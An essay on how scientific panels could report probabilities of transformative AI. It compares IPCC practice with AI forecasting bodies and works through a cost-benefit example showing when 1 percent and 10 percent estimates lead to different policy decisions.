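An AI panel could adopt the fixed phrases now, but it would have to choose them carefully. A member who puts the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent and one who puts it at 0.4 percent could both sign a statement calling it "very unlikely", which would hide their disagreement. Only "exceptionally unlikely" matches the claim that the chance is below 1 percent. To show the disagreement, the panel would do better to publish each member's estimate.

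A separate rating of confidence, like Karnofsky's "moderate robustness", would also apply to forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. An honest rating would be low for most of them, because the evidence is indirect and the experts disagree. Readers could easily mistake "low confidence" for "low probability". But a forecast of 1 percent would also be rated low confidence, meaning that further investigation could well produce a much higher number.

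The climate panel's models are much harder for AI forecasters to imitate. Research groups around the world build climate models from the same physics, test them against past temperatures and compare their results. AI forecasters have no such shared theory, and a few people choose the inputs to their models. Ten such models might agree only because their builders used the same METR charts.

The IPCC also separates the physical question from the political one by asking how much warming would follow from a given level of emissions. An AI panel could do the same by forecasting capabilities under several assumptions about regulation and spending on computing power. The two questions would be harder to separate for AI, because AI can help design better AI, and an impressive new system may change how much companies invest and how strictly governments regulate.

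Slow publication is another obstacle. A full round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. AI100 reports every five years, and its 2021 report missed most of the rise of chatbots. The International AI Safety Report appears yearly and had two shorter updates between its first two editions. Even so, Bengio had to add a note to the 2025 edition about a new OpenAI model whose results appeared after the writing was finished.

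### A panel that gave probabilities

Scientists can put numbers on AI risks if the organisers of a study ask for them. In June 2026, researchers led by a group at MIT published a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI, using probabilities and a threshold of 10 percent. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer separately, see an anonymous summary of all the answers and then answer again. This keeps senior people from dominating a meeting, and the experts don't have to agree on a shared statement. It can also bring answers closer together without making them more accurate, because some people will change their answers just to match the group.

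The study covers harm by 2030 and does not forecast the arrival of transformative AI. Existing AI can cause many kinds of serious harm, so an expert may put the probability of one of them above 10 percent and still think transformative AI is decades away.

A threshold is useful for sorting a long list, but it discards information about small probabilities. With a threshold of 10 percent, a risk of 9 percent falls in the same group as a risk of one in a million, so for small probabilities the number itself is more useful than knowing whether it is above or below the threshold.

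### From a marginal idea to a paper by leading scientists

On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The AAAI panel had been sceptical of this idea in 2009. Hinton and Bengio are among the most respected scientists in the field, and Pachocki and Clark work at companies that are trying to automate AI research. Critics can no longer dismiss the subject, as many did then, on the grounds that the warnings come from outside AI.

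The signatures are evidence of what informed people take seriously, and only indirectly of how probable an intelligence explosion is. The signatories chose to write the paper, so their agreement does not show what AI researchers as a whole believe. Clark and Pachocki have better information than most outsiders, but they also have a commercial interest in AI's importance. Regardless of who signs a paper about it, the case for an intelligence explosion now has to be judged on evidence that did not exist in 2009, such as METR's measurements at Anthropic.

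Bengio co-wrote the paper and chairs the International AI Safety Report. As a co-author he can argue that a possibility deserves much more attention, but as chair he has to represent colleagues who find related scenarios implausible. The paper is therefore a better source for his own views, and the report for how divided the experts are.

### Two duties that conflict

Scientific panels have a duty not to lend their authority to weakly supported numbers, because politicians will quote a figure from an official report without its caveats. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities in policy for much the same reason. Panels also have a duty to include severe outcomes even when they are improbable or hard to estimate. A panel needs to follow both duties if it is to cover the outcomes that matter most without the risk of frightening people with guesses.

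The IPCC faced this conflict in 2007. Its models could not represent ice sheets sliding into the sea faster and faster, so its projected sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s left out most of that effect. The IPCC acknowledged this and warned that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit, but many readers treated it as one. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that the search for consensus had led the IPCC to neglect the kind of uncertainty that policymakers needed to know about. By 2021 the IPCC was printing the possibility of a 2-metre rise beside the main range and marking it as low confidence.

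The AAAI panel had no good estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion, yet it wanted to use scientists' authority to tell the public that the chance was low. This broke the first duty by playing down a risk, whereas people usually worry about scientists exaggerating one. A panel that doesn't mention transformative AI can mislead people in the same way, because many readers will assume that the probability is close to zero.

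Publishing a severe outcome with a range and a low confidence rating largely meets both duties. For transformative AI by 2036, a panel might publish its members' lowest and highest probabilities, the main reason for each, and an event that would change each side's mind. A newspaper could still print only the highest number, but this would be more useful than "low likelihood" because others could later check which members had been closer.

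### When 1 percent and 10 percent lead to different decisions

Policymakers don't always need a panel to settle the number. Suppose that a government could prepare for transformative AI by 2036, and that the preparation would prevent $100 billion of damage if it arrived and do nothing if it didn't. On average, preparing is worthwhile if

probability × damage prevented > cost of preparing

The lowest probability that justifies it is therefore the cost divided by the damage prevented:

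| Cost of preparing | Probability needed | Decision at 1% | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.5% | Prepare | Prepare |
| $2 billion | 2% | Don't prepare | Prepare |
| $20 billion | 20% | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |

The dispute changes the decision only for measures that cost between 1 and 10 percent of the damage they would prevent. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can agree to support the $500 million plan and oppose the $20 billion one.

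If the official responsible for the $2 billion plan finds the two numbers equally credible, she should use their average, 5.5 percent. The expected saving is then $5.5 billion, which exceeds the plan's cost, so she should prepare. An IPCC-style verdict of "very unlikely" would not have helped her decide, because it covers everything from zero to 10 percent and the plan is worth its cost only if the probability is above 2 percent.

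We can use the same figures to calculate the value of a better forecast. If she prepares now, the expected net gain is 5.5 − 2, or $3.5 billion. Suppose she could first learn from a perfect study which probability was right. Half the time it would be 10 percent and she would prepare, for a net gain of $8 billion; the other half it would be 1 percent and she would do nothing, for a gain of zero. The average gain is $4 billion, so the study is worth at most $0.5 billion. It is worth nothing for the other two plans, because neither result would change her decision.

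The more damage a measure would prevent, the lower the probability of that damage can be and still justify the cost. If the $2 billion plan would prevent $10 trillion of damage, a probability of 0.02 percent is enough. The plan is then justified whether the probability is 1 or 10 percent, but not if it is one in 10,000, and forecasters are worst at telling such tiny probabilities apart. An advocate can also justify almost any cheap measure by imagining a large enough disaster, so the estimate of damage needs as much scrutiny as the probability.

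Disagreement about the probability matters again when a measure is expensive. A long pause in AI development might prevent the same $10 trillion of damage but cost $500 billion in delayed medicines and lost growth, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability of the damage were above 5 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 1 percent would oppose the pause and someone who puts it at 10 percent would support it, though both would pay for the $2 billion plan. If the pause had only an even chance of preventing the damage, the threshold would double to 10 percent, and the person at 10 percent would be undecided.
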